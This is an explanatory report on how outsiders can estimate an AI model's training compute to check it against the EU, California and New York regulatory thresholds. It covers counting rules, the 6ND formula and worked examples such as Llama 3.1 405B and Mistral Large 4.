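# Estimating AI training compute from outside to check claims about regulatory thresholds

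## The legal thresholds and what developers disclose

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The European Union, California and New York impose extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. The figure is seldom public, so a regulator, researcher or journalist who wants to know whether a model exceeds a threshold usually has to estimate its training compute from its size, the chips that trained it or its test scores.

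### Basic terms

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed, so calculating training compute from it also requires the number of chips and how long they ran. A chip that completed 10^15 operations every second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them, while 10,000 such chips sharing the work would finish in under twelve days.

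A language model consists of billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters, and processes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. During training, the model predicts tokens, and software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Each token requires a certain number of operations per parameter, so training compute increases with model size and the amount of text. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small share of the parameters, called the active parameters, are used for any given token. Their training compute depends on the number of active parameters, which can be far below the advertised size.

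Developers train models in stages. Pre-training is the first long run on a large body of data. Post-training is all later training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing good answers.

Lawmakers wanted a number that tracks how capable a model is and that the developer knows before release, and training compute meets both requirements. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that third parties such as cloud companies can potentially check compute without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so the duties fall on the developers with the most resources. They concede that the link to capability is weakening, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute and newer models gain ability after training by reasoning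 at greater length when they answer. They still rate training compute the best measure available before deployment.

### The two lines in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The Act gives no compute figure for this category, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because training a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data typically takes about that much compute. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold but falls outside the category if transcription is all it does well. Providers of general-purpose models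 must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on.

The second line is a hundred times higher and sits in the statute itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current wording. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, when the cumulative computation behind its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a total that takes in more than the main training run. Its provider must then do several further things:

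- evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A provider can contest the presumption, but the European Commission has made this difficult. The provider carries the burden of proof, cannot rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission considers its arguments. It can argue that the model does not match the most advanced models of the day. In assessing this, the Commission will also weigh how far the model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider at 1.2×10^25 has a better case, other things equal, than one at 8×10^25.

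The Commission may still designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Because developers reserve their chips before a large run begins, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, and to notify then if the estimate is above the threshold. A developer whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The notification should state the amount to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3×10^25) and describe the method used to estimate it. The Commission therefore has the number that outsiders are trying to estimate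 for every properly notified model. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission may designate the model once it learns of the model.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

The 10^25 figure dates from 2023, and critics have long called it outdated. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In February 2026 an internal Commission document set priorities for such legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that these included a review of the compute threshold, while Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the criteria for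 designating models had become a lower priority. Two months later Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", amended the AI Act in July but left the threshold unchanged, and the text that Osborne Clarke updated on 30 July still has 10^25 in Article 51. That is the number to test against for now, though it is worth rechecking before use.

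### California and New York

The two American state laws set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count too, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats.

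Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

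New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 compute threshold and revenue test. One difference is that developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Under both state statutes, training compute alone determines whether a model is a frontier model. Unlike under the AI Act, a developer can't exempt a model above the threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and neither state has a procedure for covering a capable model below it. Whether a developer owes the heavier duties also depends on its revenue, which a compute estimate can't show.

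### What reaches the public

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its training compute. In the EU, the figure is part of the technical documentation required by Article 53, which the provider gives to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Confidentiality rules then protect it. Firms that build on the model receive a separate file about its capabilities and limitations, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Notifications go to the AI Office through a secure platform, EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

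Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, do not have to draw up the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. So a provider that concludes such a model is below 10^25 also does not have to keep the documentation that would show how much compute it used.

A public list of models with systemic risk could settle many cases. Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that one is published and kept up to date, subject to trade secrets, but none appears to have been published as of early October 2026. The European Commission's 3 August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), described a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream firms, but did not mention a list. The information exists, as the Commission has confirmed that the AI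 Office has been receiving material from providers of the most advanced models since August 2025. Even a complete list would leave gaps, since a model could be missing because it is below the threshold or because its provider never notified the Commission.

California's transparency reports must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute. Still, if a developer expressly files a report as a frontier developer, that is fair evidence that it believes its model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

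Developers volunteer little information and, by the latest broad measure, are disclosing less than before. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of how open the large developers are, reported that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in a year. Training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about. For reasoning models, which depend heavily on post-training, Erben and colleagues found that only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

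Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of notable models, chosen for reasons such as heavy citation, wide use or record performance. According to its paper *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the database listed 70 notable base models for 2023 and had a reported or estimated compute value for 44 of them. There was too little information to estimate compute for the other 26.

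Training compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and count them. Some developers of these models also publish their own compute figures. In 2024, Meta reported that pre-training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and it published the parameter and token counts that let outsiders check this figure.

### Where an estimate decides something

The leading developers' main models passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP some time ago. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest 2023 model in its database, used about 5×10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which uses the same database, reports about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 by April 2025. Epoch AI's own count of models above 10^25 passed 30 by June. The first model it placed above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3,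 released in February 2025.

Both groups forecast how the numbers will grow.

| Forecast | Line | By | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

The ranges mean different things. Kumar and Manning give 90% confidence intervals. They fitted their model to releases from 2017 to 2023 and assumed that computing for AI grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's ranges run from the central result of a cautious scenario to that of an aggressive one. The scenarios differ mainly in how much is spent on the largest training run and how many developers keep up with it.

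Neither forecast counts exactly the models that the law covers. Some models in Kumar and Manning's total will never reach the EU market, and Kumar and Manning thought it unclear whether the Act would cover image and video generators (the Commission's later guidelines can include them). The counts may also be too low, because firms that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. Its coverage is also worse at lower compute levels: it knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23, but only 156 were notable enough for the database behind its forecast. Many compute figures near a threshold are outside estimates, so some models are probably counted on the wrong side.

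The growth makes a fixed threshold less selective. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but more than 20 models already exceeded 10^25 FLOP in spring 2025. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would come closer to their aim, since Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run to date.

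Growth in training compute changes which models are hard to classify. Those near 10^25 are second-tier models, many of them open-weight, from developers with smaller budgets than the leaders, while those near 10^26 include some of the leading models. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction would be good enough to place a model estimated at 5×10^25 above the European threshold, because the low end is 1.7×10^25. A model estimated at 2×10^25 could fall on either side.

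How accurate an estimate must be also depends on the claim being checked. A developer's claim that its model is below the threshold relieves it of duties and is the hardest to confirm from outside, because the checker needs an upper bound on all the compute the law counts, including unannounced training runs. A lower bound is enough to show that a model is above the threshold. If pre-training alone took more than 10^25 FLOP, any compute the checker missed can only raise the total.

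An analyst needs to establish what a developer's stated figure includes, then put lower and upper bounds on it. A company could truthfully publish 8×10^24 FLOP for pre-training and still have to notify the Commission if post-training and other work that the law counts added another 3×10^24.

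## Which operations the law counts

The EU threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, but Article 51 of the AI Act does not list what goes into that total. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds only that it covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training data). The working rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

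The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has said it will review them when experience, technology or a court ruling requires it, so an analyst should check for a newer version before starting. In May 2026 the Commission's download page still offered the text of 18 July 2025, unamended. At the end of July, *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gave later dates for the guidelines but described the same 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

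### What goes into the total

"Training compute" has two meanings in the annex. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, and this is the count to compare with 10^23 FLOP. To find out whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider has to compare a broader count, the model's cumulative training compute, with 10^25 FLOP.

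As a general rule, providers should include in the broad count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Every operation that goes directly into updating the parameters counts, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The compute count continues across versions of a model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as development of the same model, even after release. A developer that improves a released model and sells it under another name is therefore still adding to the original total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that under the final text only downstream firms can create a new model by modifying an existing one. A provider might argue that later updates fall outside the total because the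 recital refers to work before deployment. The Commission's instruction to monitor compute throughout the model's life suggests it would disagree.

Synthetic data is harder to account for. Generating text takes only forward passes, which run the model's input through its parameters to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. If the generated data is not publicly accessible, the forward passes used to generate it count, including those for samples the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts.

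Generating samples that are later discarded can take more compute than the training itself. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to filling in its model database, a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Training on a sample therefore takes about three times as much compute as generating it with a model of the same size. If a developer generates 100 samples of equal length and trains once on ten of them, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training. An outsider who knows only how much data went into training would miss most of the combined compute.

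If a developer merges or averages the parameters of several models, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, the compute that produced those parameters counts toward the new model's total. For example, if a firm takes an open-weight model trained with 6×10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 5×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither stage did alone.

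### What the Commission leaves out

The annex also has a list of compute that providers can leave out, which the Commission says may change as technology evolves:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data;
- evaluations, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which improve the model only through what people learn from them;
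- training the teacher in distillation, where one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher);
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass, which developers sometimes delete to save memory and calculate again later.

The exclusions for teachers and reward models cover only the training of those models. If a teacher generates private data for a student, its forward passes count under the rule on synthetic data. The annex has no specific rule for the passes in which a reward model scores answers, but these contribute to the student's capabilities, so the general rule suggests that they count.

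Some of the boundaries depend on company decisions that outsiders can rarely check. Compute used to generate samples that the developer later filters out of a successful dataset counts, but compute used in a failed data-generation experiment does not, and the developer decides which category applies. Publishing a dataset seems to remove the compute used to generate it from the total, but the Commission has not specified when the data must become public.

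The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from a consortium of AI developers, recommends two of the same exclusions. It would leave out recomputed activations because recomputing them saves memory without making the model more capable, and discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. The second argument is weaker, since an abandoned run can be expensive and the developer can learn from it how to make the final model better. Because the law excludes many of the operations that a developer's chips perform, an outside analyst who counts everything a computing cluster did will usually get too high a total.

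### Precision and the 30% margin

Developers can train with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, so an analyst should not discount 8-bit operations for being faster. Erben and colleagues recommend the same treatment, reasoning that models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions differ only slightly in capability.

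Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A provider that reports 2.3×10^25 FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from about 1.6×10^25 to 3.0×10^25.

Because of the margin, any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 means the true total could fall on either side of the 10^25 threshold. The duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, so a provider that arrives in good faith at 9×10^24 does not have to notify yet, although the true total could be as high as 1.17×10^25. If an outsider calculates 1.1×10^25 for the same model, that figure is compatible with the provider's estimate and does not show that the provider broke the rules.

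### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the Commission's approach, a firm that modifies another firm's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the change is large enough. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed figure would treat them unequally.

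A firm that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it takes on a provider's duties. If the original model does not pose systemic risk, the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need only cover the modification. If the original does pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach this level and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

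The modifier often has the same problem as any other outsider, because the original developer may not have disclosed its training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed value:

| Original model | Normal limit for the modification | Limit if the original's compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Poses systemic risk | One third of its training compute | One third of 10^25, about 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
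| Other general-purpose model | One third of its training compute | One third of 10^23, about 3.3×10^22 FLOP |

The fallback can be much stricter than the normal rule. A third of the 3.8×10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3×10^25, so a firm that used 5×10^24 FLOP to modify that model would be well below the normal limit but above the fallback. The relative difference is greater for smaller models. If the original model took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, the normal limit is 2×10^24, about 60 times the fallback. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the original model's training compute if they have any reasonable basis for doing so.

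The one-third test also leaves a gap. If one firm trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. The second firm is not a provider under the indicative test, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first firm's own training stayed below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model or decide that the test does not suit the case, but an estimate above 10^25 would not by itself show that either firm had failed to notify.

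### The scheme proposed for the Joint Research Centre

Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla worked out a different set of counting rules in their study for the Joint Research Centre. These are a proposal by outside experts and do not represent the Commission's position. For an activity whose status is unclear, they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
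2. Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

The activity counts if the answer to either question is yes. An example for the second question is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on the result, so counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The search counts because it produced positions suited to the program's current ability, which would have been much less useful for training another model.

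Erben and colleagues would also require two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and training data, and would compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For 23 models with both kinds of estimate, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. At that difference, the geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each estimate.

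The study averages the estimates inconsistently, using the geometric mean in its main text and the slightly lower harmonic mean in its annex. The choice matters only when the average is close to the threshold. For example, estimates of 8.5×10^24 and 1.19×10^25 have a geometric mean just above 10^25 and a harmonic mean just below it. A more serious problem with averaging is that the hardware estimate usually includes operations outside the legal definition, so the mean combines the legal quantity with a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a single estimate is enough.

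Their third rule would let providers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asked about a particular one. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is slightly above the error they found in the averaged estimates. The Commission's 30% is a separate allowance, which covers error in an estimate of total compute. If a provider used the 20% rule in full, a tracked figure of 8×10^24 could correspond to a true total of 10^25.

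The two sets of rules differ most on synthetic data. The Commission considers whether the data is public, while Erben and colleagues consider whether another developer could reuse it. They would leave out the compute used to generate an ordinary private dataset, because the same data could train any number of models and an auditor would struggle to tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A check against the EU threshold should use the Commission's rule.

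The Commission and Erben and colleagues also count combined models differently. When several models share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the further training of each model. The Commission says only that the compute behind the combined parameters counts, though counting the same operations twice would make little sense. The two methods differ more when a developer builds a new model from existing ones. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each, the Commission's rule would give 10^26 FLOP before any further training. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP. They accept that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, but had seen no evidence that anyone had.

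A smaller difference concerns models that train each other. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces examples, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both, since each model's training depends on the other's current state. The Commission's exclusion for auxiliary models has no exception for this case.

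### California and New York

California's statutory definition of a frontier model counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore can't stay below the 10^26 threshold by treating post-training as a separate project.

The definition has no rules on synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or failed experiments, and no margin of error. It also has no equivalent of the one-third rule, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model could, on a literal reading, have a model above the threshold, because the original run counts toward the total.

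Under the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model made by distilling a frontier model could itself qualify as a frontier model without reaching 10^26 operations. If that clause applies, an estimate of the distilled model's own training compute cannot show that the model is outside the law. New York amended the Act in 2026, so any check of a fine-tuned or distilled model should use the amended definition, not summaries of the 2025 bill.

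### Why Epoch AI's figure is not the legal figure

Outside checks often begin with Epoch AI's database. Its main compute field covers pre-training, including that of any pre-trained base models the developer used as components. A separate field covers training that the developer describes as fine-tuning, along with any distinct phase of training that starts from a pre-trained model. A model with 9×10^24 FLOP in the main field and 1.5×10^24 in the fine-tuning field is above the EU threshold, but a reader who looked only at the main field would conclude that it was below. An empty fine-tuning field doesn't show that the developer did no fine-tuning.

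Epoch AI has no rule for counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, and an estimate based on parameters and training tokens leaves it out. The recorded figure will therefore often be lower than the legal total, even when the estimate is accurate for the training it covers. Like the guidelines, the database does not adjust for number format. Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, but some technical papers count it as one, so an analyst who copies figures from those papers without checking may be off by a factor of two.

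Each entry has a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of three in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The label describes the least certain of the entry's figures for compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more accurate than the label suggests. But even "Confident" allows much more error than the 30% the Commission accepts from providers.

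The table compares the broad EU count with the other definitions. "Unclear" means that the definition does not settle the point.

| Activity | European Commission (10^25 threshold) | Erben and colleagues | California | Epoch AI (main field) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts | Separate column for fine-tuning |
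| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts only if specific to the model's current state | Unclear | Unclear |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if reusable | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training a distillation teacher | Does not count | Does not count, unless teacher and student train each other | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Does not count, unless the two models train each other | Unclear | Unclear |
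| Evaluations | Does not count | Does not count | Unclear | Unclear |
| Failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count | Unclear | Unclear |
| Recomputing activations | Does not count | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Earlier training of a single base model | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Earlier training of several models built into one | Counts for all of them | Largest model only | Unclear | Counts for base models used as components |

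## Estimating from model size and training data

Pre-training usually accounts for much of a model's legal total, and its compute depends mainly on two numbers: how many parameters the model uses for each token and how many tokens the developer trains it on. If C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, then

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The European Commission (2025) calls this the architecture-based approach. A shorter name is the operation count. The alternative is the hardware count, which uses chips and running time. Epoch AI prefers the operation count when a developer has published enough information for one, because a hardware count usually requires an assumption about how efficiently the chips ran. When both are possible, they tend to agree within a factor of two.

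### Where the six comes from

In a forward pass, the model multiplies each incoming number by a parameter and adds the result to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters uses 2N operations for each token.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because the software has to calculate both how the error would change if each layer's parameters changed and how it would change if the layer's input changed. It uses the first result to adjust the parameters and passes the second back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N operations per token, bringing the total to 6N.

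Adjusting the parameters adds very little computation, because developers process a large batch of text before each adjustment. Erben and colleagues also leave out steps such as normalisation, which rescales numbers between layers, because these are a tiny part of the total computation.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token, or 6×10^21 FLOP for a trillion tokens. The European Commission used this formula for six of the eight small models behind its 10^23 FLOP threshold. One of them has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.7×10^23 FLOP.

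The formula also leaves out recomputed activations, which the Commission does not count. A developer that recomputes all of them runs an extra forward pass, so its chips perform about 8ND operations.

### Choosing the right N and D

The most damaging mistake is to use a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of the parameters active for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the training compute of several open models, including Trinity Large. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 1.3×10^24 FLOP. The total parameters would give 4.1×10^25 FLOP, wrongly putting the model at four times the EU threshold.

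N should also exclude the table that turns each incoming token into a list of numbers. The model only looks up a row in this table, so the table's parameters add no operations. Epoch AI's worked example is the original Transformer, a translation model trained on 7.5 billion tokens, with about 213 million parameters, 62 million of them in such tables. Using all the parameters gives 9.6×10^18 FLOP, while excluding the tables gives 6.8×10^18, close to the 7.0×10^18 that Epoch AI gets by counting layer by layer. The relative error shrinks as models grow. A table for 128,000 tokens with 16,000 numbers in each row has about 2 billion parameters, which is half a percent of a 400-billion-parameter model.

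D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. One of the European Commission's examples is a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the formula gives about 1.5×10^23 FLOP. An analyst who used the dataset size as D would get an answer 164 times too low.

If a developer trains in several stages, the analyst should calculate 6ND for each stage and add the results. Some stages update only part of the model. Developers may, for example, freeze a finished language model and train new parts that let it handle images. A frozen parameter costs four operations per token because the software skips the calculation used to adjust it but still has to pass the error back through it. Erben and colleagues give the formula for such a stage as

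C ≈ (2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

For a 100-billion-parameter model with 5 billion trainable parameters, this comes to 410 billion operations per token, compared with 600 billion if every parameter were trainable. Frozen layers with nothing trainable before them require only two operations per parameter, because the error doesn't need to be passed back through them. An analyst who doesn't know which layers were frozen can use six operations per parameter throughout and treat the result as an upper bound.

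Erben and colleagues also suggest a much lower coefficient, perhaps 0.16, for large models trained with one-bit parameters, which replace multiplications with simpler operations. This figure is unsuitable for checking a legal threshold because they obtained it by dividing six by the energy saved per operation, about 38-fold, while the threshold is defined in operations. Removing every multiplication but keeping the additions would only halve the number of operations.

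### Long texts

The formula omits the operations that language models use to compare each token with the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. The number of these operations per token grows with the length of the training texts, because a token late in a long document is compared with more tokens than one near the start.

The size of this cost depends on the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. A standard layer of width d has about 12d² parameters and performs 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. Comparing a token with one earlier token and drawing information from it takes about 4d operations. In a text of L tokens, the average token has L/2 tokens before it, so attention adds about 2Ld. The extra cost, as a share of the cost that 6ND already covers, is therefore about

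L ÷ (12 × d)

The backward pass roughly triples both parts, so the share stays the same over the whole of training.

The European Commission's guidelines include a similar test in a footnote, but the wording appears to contain a mistake. It treats a model as large enough for the simple formula if it has well over a twelfth as many parameters as there are input tokens. Under a literal reading, a model with a few hundred thousand parameters would pass with 128,000-token texts. The comparison only makes sense if it uses the model's width instead of its parameter count.

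### Checking the formula on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because it is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

This matches Meta's own figure, which confirms the arithmetic. Meta may have used the same formula, though, so the match isn't independent evidence of the compute used.

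Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula's result with a more detailed calculation that accounted for text length. Most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. The detailed calculation gave 4.06×10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula's result was about 6% too low.

The rule for long texts explains the gap. The model's configuration file gives a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% to the compute for the shorter texts and 67% for the longer ones. The average, weighted by each group's share of the training, is about 7%, which raises the simple estimate to roughly 4.07×10^25.

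A 6% error doesn't affect whether Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because its training compute was nearly four times that amount. It passed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training. But for a model estimated at 9.5×10^24 FLOP, a similar upward correction would bring the total just above the threshold.

The correction grows quickly with text length. At the same width, training on texts of a million tokens would make attention take about five times as much compute as everything in the formula. Few developers would do much of their training at that length, and some newer designs limit how many earlier tokens each token is compared with. The longest input a model accepts is therefore a poor guide to the average length of its training texts. Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula for most training phases,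 and a detailed one if training moves mainly to texts above 100,000 tokens or if the hardware count gives a very different answer.

### When the token count is secret

Developers of open-weight models often publish the size of a model but not the amount of data. An analyst can then turn the formula round and ask how many tokens it would take to reach the threshold:

D = threshold ÷ (6 × N)

| Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP | Tokens needed for 10^26 FLOP |
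|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 128 trillion | 1,280 trillion |
| 52 billion | 32 trillion | 321 trillion |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 167 trillion |
| 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a current example. When the company released a preview in October 2026, Gerke reported in *Large 4* that the model had about 49 billion active parameters out of a trillion. At that size, pre-training would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral AI's product page, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), now lists 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion, which lowers the number of tokens needed to 32 trillion. The page doesn't say how many tokens the model was trained on.

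Other developers' disclosures show whether 32 trillion tokens is a realistic amount of training data. The last column gives the pre-training compute for a model with 52 billion active parameters trained on each amount of data. The figures come from *ÜberWeb*, except for Meta's own count for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Disclosed training tokens | Compute at 52 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
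| SmolLM3-3B | 11 trillion | 3.4×10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 4.9×10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 5.3×10^24 |
| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 28 trillion | 8.7×10^24 |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 36 trillion | 1.1×10^25 |

Pre-training alone could have taken Mistral Large 4 past the EU threshold, but only if Mistral AI used nearly as many tokens as Qwen3, which has the highest count in the table. With a token count like Trinity Large's, pre-training would have used about half the threshold amount of compute. Trinity Large is arguably the closer comparison, since it is also a large mixture-of-experts model, while the models in the table with 28 trillion tokens or more are all small. But it is only one model, and developers have increased their datasets quickly. Meta went from 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to about 15 trillion for Llama 3.

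None of this shows that Mistral Large 4 is below the threshold. Other developers' datasets don't limit what Mistral AI could have used, and the legal total also includes post-training and private synthetic data. If pre-training used 28 trillion tokens, another 1.3×10^24 FLOP would bring the total to 10^25. Training on long texts would also add to the total, and the model accepts up to a million tokens at once. The separate part that processes images would have added only about 3% even if it had processed as many tokens as the main model, because it has 1.6 billion parameters.

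According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company's documents don't show how the model is classified under the AI Act. The model's size alone is consistent with training compute above or below the EU threshold.

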